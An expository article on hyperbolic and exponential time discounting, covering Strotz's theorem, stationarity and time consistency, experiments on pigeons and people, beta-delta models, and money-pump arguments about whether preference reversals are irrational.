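# Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversal and the argument that coherent agents discount exponentially

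## Why only a constant discount rate keeps a plan stable: Strotz's result

Saving for old age, giving up cigarettes and planting trees all trade an earlier benefit for a later one. Economists and psychologists model such choices with a discount function, which gives the weight an agent now places on a reward depending on the delay before receiving it. An immediate reward has weight 1. If a reward due in a year has weight 0.8, then 100 units in a year count for as much as 80 units today.

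People and animals often prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are distant, then switch to the smaller, sooner one when it comes close. A switch like this, caused only by the passage of time, is called a preference reversal. (Decision theorists also use the term for an unrelated finding, that people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.) In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1955) asked which discount functions prevent such switches. He found that only exponential functions do, which are those where each additional unit of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. The proof is short algebra, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

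### Samuelson's exponential model

Exponential discounting became the standard model in economics after 1937, when Paul Samuelson set it out in a five-page article. He valued a stream of consumption by adding up the utility of each period, with a weight that shrinks at a constant rate:

value now = u₀ + k·u₁ + k²·u₂ + k³·u₃ + …

Here u₃, for example, is the utility of the period three steps from now, and k is a fixed number. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write k as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. A rate of 25 per cent per period gives k = 0.8.

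As Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson wanted to measure utility from observable behaviour, needed some rule for comparing utilities at different dates, and took a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He did not claim that a rational agent must discount this way, or that real people do. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a discounted sum of utilities, and he disavowed any connection between his notion of utility and welfare. Near the end he remarked that his agent would make the same decisions if it discounted afresh from each new present, which is half of what Strotz later proved. Fievet reads a standard of rationality into that remark, but this reading is hard to accept because Samuelson introduced the remark as "a less important point". Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success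 to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from a set of axioms in 1960, but he did not argue for it as a norm either.

### One choice on two days

Suppose an agent can have 16 units on Tuesday or 30 units on Wednesday. The units measure value to the agent, so diminishing returns don't affect the comparison. The agent multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). This is the simplest case of hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at short delays and more slowly at long ones.

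On Monday, the 16 units due on Tuesday are one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 units due on Wednesday are two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 16 units are available immediately and worth the full 16, while the 30 units are one day away and worth 30/2 = 15. The agent now takes the 16, although it has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed.

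An exponential discounter cannot do this. With d days to go until Tuesday, it compares 16·kᵈ with 30·kᵈ⁺¹. Dividing both by kᵈ leaves 16 against 30k, which does not depend on d. If k is above 16/30, or about 0.53, the agent waits. If k is lower, it takes the smaller reward. Either way, its choice is the same on every day. With k = 0.9, the values are 14.4 and 24.3 on Monday, then 16 and 27 on Tuesday. With k = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5 on Monday, then 16 and 15 on Tuesday. The agent with k = 0.5 has the same values on Tuesday as the hyperbolic agent and makes the same choice, but it already planned on Monday to take the 16.

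### The theorem and its proof

Strotz imagined a person with a fixed stock to consume over a period of time. The person chooses the plan that seems best now, but is free to change it later. To value a plan at time τ, the person multiplies the utility of consumption at each date t by a weight λ(t − τ) and adds up the results. The weight depends on how far t is from the present, so the curve of weights moves forward with the present and keeps its shape.

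A date can also matter for its own sake. In Strotz's example, he may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is a certain distance off, or because it is his birthday. The birthday enters the utility function, and its effect there does not change as the day approaches. The discount weight depends only on the distance, which is therefore the only one of the two that can make the plan unstable.

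The proof is easiest in whole days. Let w(d) be the weight at a delay of d days. An agent choosing between x after d days and y after d + 1 days prefers to wait when

w(d + 1)/w(d) > x/y.

The right-hand side stays the same as the days go by, but the left-hand side may change. If it takes different values at two delays, there are rewards x and y whose ratio falls between those values, and the agent wants to wait at one delay but refuses at the other. In the running example, the left-hand side is 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday, and 16/30 lies between them. To avoid this reversal for every pair of rewards, the agent must have the same left-hand value, k, at every delay. Then w(1) = k, w(2) = k·k, and in general w(t) = kᵗ. Conversely, with weights kᵗ, the delay cancels out of the comparison, as shown above.

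Strotz reached the same conclusion with calculus. The best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit of consumption adds the same discounted utility at every date. A plan made today and a plan made later can both meet that condition only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at all delays, which means it has the form kᵗ. He called this the "harmony case" and illustrated it with dates. If 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, someone who divides a sum between those two years in 1956 will confirm the division in 1957. He also showed that the result holds however complicated the utility function and constraints are, provided the present date affects the problem only by shifting the discount weights in time.

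The theorem is that only a constant discount rate guarantees a stable plan for all possible rewards. A hyperbolic discounter does not reverse its preference for every pair of rewards. If the later reward in the example were 40 units instead of 30, the agent would value it at 13.3 on Monday, against 8 for the earlier reward, and at 20 against 16 on Tuesday, so it would wait as planned.

The theorem also puts no limit on how much an agent discounts, and it gives no reason to discount at all. An agent with k = 0.01 cares almost nothing about tomorrow and an agent with k = 1 gives all dates equal weight, but neither ever changes its plan. Strotz allowed for the second case, a discount function that is "perhaps even constant". *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) restates the result for factors from 0 to 1 inclusive. At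 0 the agent counts only the present moment.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The proof assumes that on Tuesday the agent applies the same curve of weights as on Monday, which is easy to miss in the example. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that discussions of discounting often conflate.

- **Stationarity**: at one moment of asking, the ranking of two rewards does not change when both are delayed equally. Someone who on Monday would rather have 30 on Wednesday than 16 on Tuesday would also, on Monday, rather have 30 on Tuesday than 16 at once.
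- **Time invariance**: preferences depend on the delay from now and not on the calendar date. Whoever prefers 16 today to 30 tomorrow on a Monday has the same preference on a Tuesday.
- **Time consistency**: the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same whenever the agent is asked. Whoever on Monday prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday still prefers it on Tuesday.

Three questions are enough to tell the properties apart. The table gives the answers of four agents.

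| Agent | On Monday: 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday? | On Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday? | On Tuesday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.9 every day | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic, weight 1/(1 + delay) | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Weights tied to dates: Monday 1, Tuesday 1/2, Wednesday 1/3 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| Exponential, but k = 0.9 on Monday and k = 0.5 on Tuesday | 30 | 30 | 16 |

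Stationarity means that the two answers given on Monday match. Time invariance means that the answer about "today or tomorrow" is the same on Monday and Tuesday. Time consistency means that the answer about Tuesday and Wednesday is the same on both days. If any two of these conditions hold, all three answers are the same, so the third condition holds too.

That is a simple case of Halevy's proposition that any two of the properties imply the third. The general proof works the same way. The notation "t: (x, s) ~ (y, r)" means that the agent, at time t, is indifferent between x at date s and y at date r. The proof starts from t: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b) and takes t′ to be any other time at which the agent is asked.

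- Given invariance and stationarity: by invariance the starting statement holds exactly when t′: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b), and by stationarity that holds exactly when t′: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b). The dates are the original ones and only the time of asking has moved, which is consistency.
- Given consistency and stationarity: by consistency the starting statement holds exactly when t′: (x, t + a) ~ (y, t + b), and by stationarity exactly when t′: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b), which is invariance.
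- Given invariance and consistency: by invariance the starting statement holds exactly when t′: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b), and by consistency exactly when t: (x, t′ + a) ~ (y, t′ + b), which is stationarity.

The sliding weight λ(t − τ) builds invariance into Strotz's problem. Under that assumption, consistency and stationarity are equivalent, and for an agent that adds up weighted utilities, stationarity means exponential weights. Without it, neither property implies the other. The agent with weights tied to dates has the same weights on Monday as the hyperbolic agent, 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but it never reverses, because on Tuesday it still values the rewards at 8 and 10. The agent in the last row discounts exponentially at every moment but still reverses, because its rate has changed overnight.

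Most researchers have put all their questions to a subject on one day, which tests stationarity. Inferring from the answers whether the subject will later abandon a plan also requires invariance, which Halevy found to be an unstated assumption in most of the literature. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, traces the confusion between stationarity and consistency to the fact that both lead to the exponential model, by different routes and under different conditions. He also quotes Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein, whose 1982 paper supplied the usual definition of stationarity, as knowing of "no persuasive argument" for it as a psychological assumption.

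Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, proves a parallel result for discount functions, in which any two of three properties again imply the third. However, he uses "stationary" for what Halevy calls "time-invariant".

### Discount functions that change with time

If an agent's weights may change as it ages, which ones keep its plans stable? Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give a complete answer for an agent that acts in discrete steps and may face chance events. They let the agent have a separate list of weights for each moment of decision. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t (k is now a date and no longer a discount factor). The agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

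d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

Each later list of weights must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the original list. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it does not change how the agent ranks them. Any other change alters the relative weight of at least two dates, and there is then a pair of rewards on those dates that the agent will rank differently from one decision to another.

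Strotz's theorem follows as a special case. If the list slides, the weight that the agent at step 2 gives to step t + 1 equals the weight that the agent at step 1 gave to step t. The condition also requires this weight to equal α(2) times the weight that the agent at step 1 gave to step t + 1. Each weight in the original list is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before, which is exponential discounting.

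If the weights stay fixed to calendar dates instead of sliding, any list of weights keeps the agent's plans consistent. One of Lattimore and Hutter's examples is power discounting, where the weight of step t is t to the power −β, with β above 1. This agent looks further ahead as it ages, roughly in proportion to its age, but it never revises a plan. The date-bound agent in the table is a three-day version with β = 1. An agent that values all rewards equally up to a fixed final date, and none after it, is also consistent.

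The result is very different if that final date moves forward with the agent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, or go on to a slightly better one: 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At the first step it sees 1/2 and 2/3, and plans to stop at the second. At the second step it sees 2/3 and 3/4, and plans to stop at the third. It goes on for ever and collects nothing. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 values the same rewards from the start at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it stops at the third step. The two-step agent's reversals favour the larger, later reward, not the immediate one, so hyperbolic discounting is only one of the ways to fail the condition.

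Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights nearly meet the condition for a stable plan, its behaviour will be nearly as good, by its original standard, as sticking to the plan.

### Naive agents, sophisticated agents and commitment

Strotz distinguished three cases in which an agent's later preferences conflict with its original plan. The agent may not notice the conflict. It may notice and restrict its future choices in advance. Or it may notice, be unable to restrict those choices, and make a plan that accounts for its future behavior. An agent that does not foresee its preference reversals is now called naive, and one that foresees them and plans for them is called sophisticated. According to Tyson, these terms apparently come from Robert Pollak's 1968 work.

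The naive agent in the running example expects 30 units throughout Monday but has only 16 at the end of Tuesday. In Strotz's consumption problem, this agent is the "spendthrift", who plans to start saving next month but, when that month comes, prefers to wait another month.

Commitment means removing or penalising one's own future options so that a present plan is carried out. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew bind him so that he cannot follow the Sirens. His everyday cases were Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which lost him interest. In the example, on Monday the agent values the 16 units at 8, the same as it would value 24 units on Wednesday. It would therefore accept a binding contract for Wednesday even if the contract cut its reward from 30 to 25. Strotz thought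 uncertainty about the future kept commitment from being more common, since people will also pay to keep their options open.

If no contract is available, the agent can still use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. Suppose that on Monday someone offers the agent 9 units immediately if it gives up the later choice between 16 and 30 units. A naive agent declines because it expects to get the 30 units, which are worth 10 to it on Monday. A sophisticated agent accepts because it knows it will take the 16 units on Tuesday, which are worth only 8 to it on Monday. The example does not settle whether either agent is irrational.

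Strotz made a mistake in this last case. He argued that the agent should replace its true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at zero delay, and then maximise as usual. This ignores how the agent discounts the more distant future. Pollak corrected him in 1968, and Encarnacion describes the method in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. The agent keeps its true discount function, starts from the last decision, works out what it will do there with whatever is left, and reasons backwards to the present.

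For example, an agent might have 110 units of food for three days, with utility equal to the logarithm of what it eats each day and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On the first day, it prefers to eat 60, 30 and 20. On the second day, with 50 left and weights of 1 and 1/2, it will eat about 33 and leave 17. A sophisticated agent foresees this and still eats 60 on the first day, because with logarithmic utility the best amount to leave doesn't depend on how its later self will divide it. If it discounted exponentially with the same first-day drop, k = 1/2, it would eat nearly 63 on the first day. Pollak proved in general that, with logarithmic utility, the sophisticated path is the same as the naive one and differs from Strotz's. The naive and sophisticated paths generally differ, but Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, found other utility functions for which they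 coincide.

Backward reasoning also has a problem when there is no last decision to start from. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game and show that their setting always has a stable policy, meaning one from which no single self wants to depart. There may be more than one. The agent that looks two steps ahead has two, stopping at any odd-numbered step or stopping at any even-numbered step, because each self stops only if it expects the next one to continue. A sophisticated agent of this kind does collect a reward, but knowing its own preferences is not enough to determine which one.

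## Hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting: the models and the evidence

Strotz thought that most people are born with a discount function of the hyperbolic kind, but he had no measurements to support this. Ainslie (1975) recounts in *Specious Reward* that earlier economists had mostly attributed impatience to improvidence, a "defect of will" or a failure to imagine distant goals. The first direct tests used pigeons.

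### Ainslie's pigeons

In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), the psychiatrist George Ainslie offered ten hungry birds a lit key. A bird that pecked it got a small portion of grain at once, and a bird that held off got a larger portion a few seconds later. Most birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a second key, available earlier in the trial, whose only effect was to keep the tempting key from appearing. Only three of the ten birds learned to peck the early key consistently, but Ainslie, in his *Annotated Bibliography*, calls their learning robust. Those three did not peck the early key when it no longer kept the tempting key from appearing. A bird with stable preferences has no use for the early key, because it can wait if it wants the larger portion.

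Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, then tested for preference reversal directly. Six pigeons chose between a green key, which gave 2 seconds of access to grain after a delay of D seconds, and a white key, which gave 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the smaller portion never brought the next meal forward. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds chose the smaller portion. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one on most or all trials. An exponential discounter would not have switched, since the gap between the portions was always 4 seconds.

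When D decreased again, four birds returned to the smaller portion and two kept choosing the larger one every time. After months of daily sessions, those two may have been choosing out of habit. The birds also chose only once per trial, so none could abandon a plan. The 1974 experiment comes closer to showing a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the same bird could act at two points in one trial.

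### The hyperbola

Ainslie took the shape of the curve from earlier work by Richard Herrnstein. Herrnstein had found in 1961 that pigeons with two keys, each paying out at unpredictable intervals, divide their pecks in proportion to the grain that each key delivers. Pecking also matched the size of the portions, and it was inversely proportional to their delay. As Ainslie (2015) explains in *The Cardinal Anomalies that Led to Behavioral Economics*, this "matching law" suggested that the value of a single reward might be inversely proportional to its delay too. Taken literally, that would make an immediate reward infinitely valuable. The standard formula, which James Mazur published in 1987, avoids this by adding 1 to the denominator:

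V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the animal discounts. A higher k means more impatience, unlike in the exponential model. The agent in the running example had k = 1.

The formula gives the exact moment of the switch. Let the smaller reward X arrive after a delay D and the larger reward Y arrive L later. The two are equally attractive when

X/(1 + kD) = Y/(1 + k(D + L)).

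Cross-multiplying and solving for D gives

D* = XL/(Y − X) − 1/k.

The agent prefers to wait for the larger reward when the smaller one is further away than D*, and takes the smaller one when it is nearer. If D* is negative, the agent always waits. In the running example D* is 16/14 − 1, or 0.14 days, so the agent gives up its plan to wait about three and a half hours before the 16 units are due. For the pigeons, if value is proportional to feeding time, D* is 4 − 1/k, which is below 4 seconds for every k. Ainslie and Herrnstein place the switches between 0.01 and 8 seconds. This range is compatible with the 4-second limit but does not confirm it.

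D* is finite however large k is, so even a very impatient hyperbolic discounter will choose the larger reward if both rewards are far enough away, unlike an impatient exponential discounter.

Ainslie's 1975 review used the curve to explain self-control as well as impulsiveness. People can bind themselves physically or socially, for example by taking Antabuse, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. They can also treat today's choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose the agent in the running example will face the same choice between 16 and 30 in five days, and believes that it will then do whatever it does today. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 16 + 16/6 = 18.7, and waiting both times is worth 15 + 30/7 = 19.3, so the agent now waits. Bundling the choices in this way doesn't change what an exponential discounter prefers, because the two rewards have the same relative value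 in both choices.

According to Ainslie, people showed the same pattern as the pigeons when choosing between periods of relief from a loud noise or sums of money delayed by weeks or years, but not when choosing between small sums paid out within one laboratory session. The hyperbola fits people's choices modestly better than the exponential. In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, it accounts for an average of 79.5 per cent of the variance in each person's answers about $100, against 73.5 per cent for the exponential. For $10,000 the figures are 69.9 and 65.6 per cent.

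### Laibson's beta-delta model

The hyperbola is awkward to use in models of saving, where exponential weights make the algebra manageable. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) popularised a compromise, in which the weights on successive periods are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

The factor δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor. The factor β, which is at most 1, is a "one time" discount on everything that is not immediate, as Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) put it in *Four Days Later in Cincinnati*. When β = 1, the model is exponential. Laibson took the form from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak on saving across generations, where β expressed how much less a generation cares about all its descendants than about itself. He replaced the generations with the successive selves of one person.

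To see when this agent reverses, let the larger reward Y come one period after the smaller reward X. While both are in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out, so the agent plans to wait if X < δY. Once X is immediate, β applies only to Y, and the agent takes X if X > βδY. A reversal therefore happens exactly when

βδY < X < δY.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the running example falls in this range, since 16 lies between 15 and 30. On Monday the agent values the rewards at 8 and 15, and on Tuesday at 16 and 15.

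Under beta-delta discounting, an agent who plans to wait for a larger reward can switch to the smaller one only when the smaller one becomes immediate, but under hyperbolic discounting the switch can happen earlier. For example, if the rewards are 21 and 27 units a day apart and k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait when the smaller reward is three days away (discounted values of 5.25 and 5.4) but not when it is two days away (7 and 6.75). Ainslie objects that the beta-delta model covers only the reversals that emotional arousal causes, and those imperfectly.

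Laibson's title compares illiquid assets to the goose that laid the golden eggs, which rewarded its owner only if left alone. His savers can hold an illiquid asset, which they must decide to sell one period before they receive the money. Suppose the agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 owns an asset that it can sell for 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. If it can sell immediately, it will sell on Tuesday, and because it foresees this on Monday, it values the asset at 8. If it must order Tuesday's sale on Monday, it places no order, receives 30 on Wednesday, and values the asset on Monday at 15. The delay is worth 7 to the agent because it has to choose on Monday, when it still prefers to wait for the larger amount. Neither an exponential discounter nor a naive agent, who expects to wait anyway, would pay for the delay. Laibson concluded that easier credit and faster access to savings could leave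 beta-delta discounters worse off.

Some people do choose commitments of this kind. Halevy, reviewing field studies, cites take-up of 35 per cent for pay schemes with a commitment feature and 11 per cent for savings accounts designed to help smokers quit.

### Asking the same people twice

Because answers from a single day can test only stationarity, Halevy questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia on two days, four weeks apart. They chose between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 paid a week later. On the first day, each student made this choice for a week beginning that day and for a week beginning four weeks later. On the second day, they chose again for the later week, which began that day. A parallel set of questions used $10. Using the students' regular tutorials made it easier for them to collect later payments and reduced their doubt that the money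 would come.

Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 (48 per cent) gave the same answer about the second week on both occasions. The share rises to almost 60 per cent if answers that differ by a dollar count as the same. Among the 61 who changed their answer, 37 moved towards the earlier payment and 24 towards the later one, a split that Halevy found was not significantly different from an even one.

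A beta-delta or hyperbolic discounter should ask for the same premium whenever the earlier payment is immediate, and a smaller one when the earlier payment is four weeks away. Only three students fit this pattern exactly, but a hyperbolic discounter who answered a little carelessly would not fit it. Another 24 students gave three different answers, and 16 of them moved towards the earlier payment over the four weeks. Counting all 16 as careless hyperbolic discounters brings the total to 19, about one in six students.

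Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, ran a similar test among farming households in Kwara State, Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between an earlier and a later date a month apart. Later vouchers were worth 200 naira and earlier ones between 100 and 200. The maximum payment was about three days' earnings. In the first round, people divided vouchers between tomorrow and in one month, and between in two months and in three. Two months later, the interviewers returned unannounced, showed people their choice for the second pair of dates, which was now approaching, and let them revise it. The table compares the 240 people who completed both rounds with Halevy's students.

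| Pattern of answers | Canada, 117 students | Nigeria, 240 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary and time consistent | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Time consistent but not stationary | 12.8% | 19.2% |
| Stationary but not time consistent | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 24.2% |

If people discounted hyperbolically and their discounting didn't change over time, the two middle rows would be empty. In Nigeria, 43.3 per cent of people violated stationarity, 43.8 per cent violated time consistency, and 24.2 per cent violated both. If the two violations were unrelated, about 19 per cent would have violated both by chance. Only 10.4 per cent violated both in the direction hyperbolic discounting predicts. The choices people make on a single day are therefore a poor guide to who will later abandon a plan.

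The earliest payment in the Nigerian experiment came the next day, so a beta-delta discounter whose "present" lasts only one day would show no reversal. The experiment can detect only smoother, hyperbolic discounting or a present that includes the next day.

A shortage of cash explains part of the pattern in both countries. The Nigerian experiment took place between planting and harvest, when households' savings were shrinking. Among people who had lost most of their wealth between rounds and could not easily borrow, 47 per cent moved towards earlier payment without having violated stationarity, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 payment on at least one occasion, and 18 of the 37 who moved towards earlier payment were among them. Someone who needs money for food this week may take it early without discounting hyperbolically.

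Some economists conclude that experiments should use work or consumption instead of money. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found that people put off unpleasant tasks more when the work was close, but made consistent choices about money. Halevy questions the design because participants made their first decisions about the tasks in a laboratory and later ones online. In *Temptation* (2024), Reddinger compared the choices workers made two days before tasks of thirty to fifty minutes with the choices they made when the work was imminent. He found more present bias when the outcome was certain than when it was risky.

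### When a changed mind is not a reversal

People may also revise a choice because they have learned something in the meantime. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2026, first circulated in 2021), Strack and Taubinsky conclude that an experimenter can almost never distinguish this from a preference reversal using revised choices alone.

One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. A week in advance, about half the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one. On the day, given a surprise chance to change, only about 20 per cent chose the healthy one. People with consistent preferences could also switch in this way if they did not know in advance how they would feel. Suppose that with probability 0.2 they will have overeaten and will prefer the healthy snack by 5 units of utility, and that with probability 0.8 they will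 prefer the unhealthy one by 1 unit. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they choose it. On the day, the 80 per cent who have not overeaten switch to the unhealthy one.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this result for options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work, where a person likes an option less the further it is from a favourite. Even an experimenter who knows the person's full advance ranking, and exactly how often each later ranking occurs, can rule out consistent preferences only if the person ranks one option above another in advance and is then certain to reverse that ranking later, which is rare in real data.

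They also show how much the estimates depend on what the experimenter assumes. In a stylised example, a person plans to split a task equally between two dates, but does 45 per cent of it on average when the first date comes. The usual assumptions, with a moderately rising cost of effort, give a β of 0.82. Other assumptions about what the person learns and when, and about how fast the cost rises, fit the same data perfectly and give values from 0.15, an extreme bias towards the present, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future.

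None of this is evidence that people are consistent. The snack story works only if a rare but strong craving for healthy food outweighs a common, weak craving for unhealthy food, and readers may find hyperbolic discounting more plausible. The story is also much less convincing for Ainslie's pigeons, which chose within seconds, in the same chamber, at a controlled body weight.

Strack and Taubinsky identify a way to measure inconsistency in people. It requires something whose value to the person stays the same between the two decisions, such as money in the distant future. The experimenter asks how much of it the person would give up for each option. If the person is consistent, the amount they state in advance should equal the average of the amounts they state on the day. In the snack example, both are 0.2 in favour of the healthy snack, even though most of the choices change.

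### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

Difficulty with the arithmetic may partly explain the shape of the discount curve. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described indirectly, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent. The second payment is worth $30.64 today whatever a person's time preferences, so any other valuation is a mistake that can cost money.

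People nevertheless valued these payments hyperbolically, undervaluing sums that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing sums that had shrunk many times. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to these answers, they obtained a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as clear present bias, although the task involved no delay. Answers to the two kinds of question correlated at 0.34. That is high for this literature, but one set of answers still accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

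Two further results support the same explanation. In a separate experiment with 645 people, those who were confident that they had chosen what was best for them discounted almost exponentially. Choices also became more hyperbolic when the experimenters wrote the payments or delays as algebraic expressions.

Banki and colleagues (2025) criticized Oprea's earlier study of lotteries, which uses the same design. Oprea replied that parts of the critique refute claims he had not made. The dispute matters here because a person who misunderstands the shrinking task may make errors that have little to do with how people think about delays. But the link between confidence and exponential choices does not depend on that task, because it comes from questions about real delays.

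The results also suggest that a hyperbolic curve need not imply preference reversals. Suppose someone marks a reward down by 20 per cent for any one-year wait and by 28 per cent for any two-year wait, whenever the wait begins, because longer intervals are hard to take fully into account. Measured from today, the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.72, which is a hyperbolic pattern. Strotz's proof would predict reversals from those weights, since 0.72/0.8 is 0.9, not 0.8. But when this person directly compares a reward in one year with a reward in two, the wait between them is one year, so the markdown is again 20 per cent. Delaying both rewards equally therefore causes no reversal. For this reason, Enke and colleagues recommend estimating present bias over money by moving both payments into the future together, a comparison they found is not distorted by errors of calculation. Halevy made the same comparison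 between his students' first two answers. On average, the students were no more impatient about a week starting at once than about a week starting a month later.

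## Whether a preference reversal makes an agent exploitable or irrational

The usual objection to preference reversals is that someone else can profit from them. Economists illustrate this with a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable to the agent at the time but together leave it with a sure loss.

### A pump for the running example

Suppose the agent with weights 1/(1 + t) holds a claim to 16 units on Tuesday. On Monday it values this claim at 8, and it would value a claim to 30 units on Wednesday at 10. A trader offers to exchange the Wednesday claim for the Tuesday claim for a fee of half a unit, and the agent accepts. On Tuesday it values the 30 units at 15 and the 16 units at 16, so it pays another half unit to swap back. It ends with the 16 units it had at the start, less two fees. Refusing both trades would have left it better off on Monday and Tuesday and no worse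 off on Wednesday.

The trader could charge almost 2 units on Monday and almost 1 on Tuesday, but the money pump soon stops working. A hyperbolic discounter changes its mind only once about any pair of dated rewards, so the trader needs a new pair for each round. An agent with circular preferences, which prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, would keep paying indefinitely.

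The trader also takes a risk, because after the first swap he owes 30 units and holds a claim to only 16. Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that only someone who knows that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices, can exploit it. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.8 would also buy the 30 units on Monday, but on Tuesday it would value them at 16.7 and keep them. A trader who had mistaken its k for 1 would lose 13.5 units.

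This pump works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent knows on Monday that it would pay to swap back on Tuesday, so it expects that making the first trade would leave it with the same 16 units less two fees. On Monday it values that outcome at 7.25 and keeping its claim at 8, so it refuses the trade.

### When foresight is not enough

Foresight does not protect against every money pump. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes an agent, Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 units on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. On Monday a trader offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday, and she accepts. On Tuesday he offers her 10 more on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday, and she accepts. She now has 50 on each day instead of 60.

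Alice would accept both offers even if she foresaw them, because Tuesday's offer arrives whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses the first, she will still accept the second and end with 70 and 20, which she values at 86 on Monday. Accepting both gives her 50 and 50, which she values at 90. Refusing both would be worth 108, but on Monday she cannot commit herself to refusing on Tuesday. In the running example, by contrast, an agent that refuses the first swap has no Wednesday claim for the trader to buy.

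Commitment would protect Alice. If she could bind herself to refuse Tuesday's offer, she would accept Monday's and keep 40 and 90 units, which she values at 112 on Monday.

### Whether paying for commitment is a loss

Now suppose the agent in the running example holds no claim and can take either 16 units on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. If it is sophisticated, it would pay up to 2 units on Monday for a contract that binds it to wait. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would wait without a contract.

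If the contract costs 1 unit, the hyperbolic agent pays 1 on Monday and receives 30 on Wednesday. It could have had the 30 for free by waiting, so it has lost a unit, just as the victim of a money pump does. But on Monday it cannot decide what it will do on Tuesday, and since it would otherwise take the 16, the contract is a good purchase.

The payment is a loss if we judge the agent's choices over the three days together, because another available sequence of choices was better on one day and worse on none. But the agent's choice on Monday is sensible given what it can control that day. The payment therefore gives the agent a reason to want stable preferences, but it does not show that an agent without them chose badly.

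### Callender's argument for exponential discounting

Strotz's theorem identifies the agents that keep to their plans, and the pump shows what some of the others may lose. It takes more to show that a rational agent must discount exponentially. Callender assembles what he considers the best argument for that conclusion, although he goes on to reject it:

1. Agents that violate time consistency are open to exploitation, and rational agents are not. Rational agents are therefore time consistent.
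2. A mere date is an arbitrary ground for a preference, and rational agents do not have arbitrary preferences. Their preferences are therefore time invariant.
3. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, as Halevy proved.
4. Stationarity and four further axioms imply that the agent ranks dated rewards as an exponential discounter does.

The axioms in the last step come from Fishburn and Rubinstein's 1982 paper. Under four of them, which are common in theories of utility, the agent can rank all dated rewards without cycles, prefers more to less on any given date, prefers to get a good thing sooner, and does not change its ranking abruptly when an amount or a date changes slightly.

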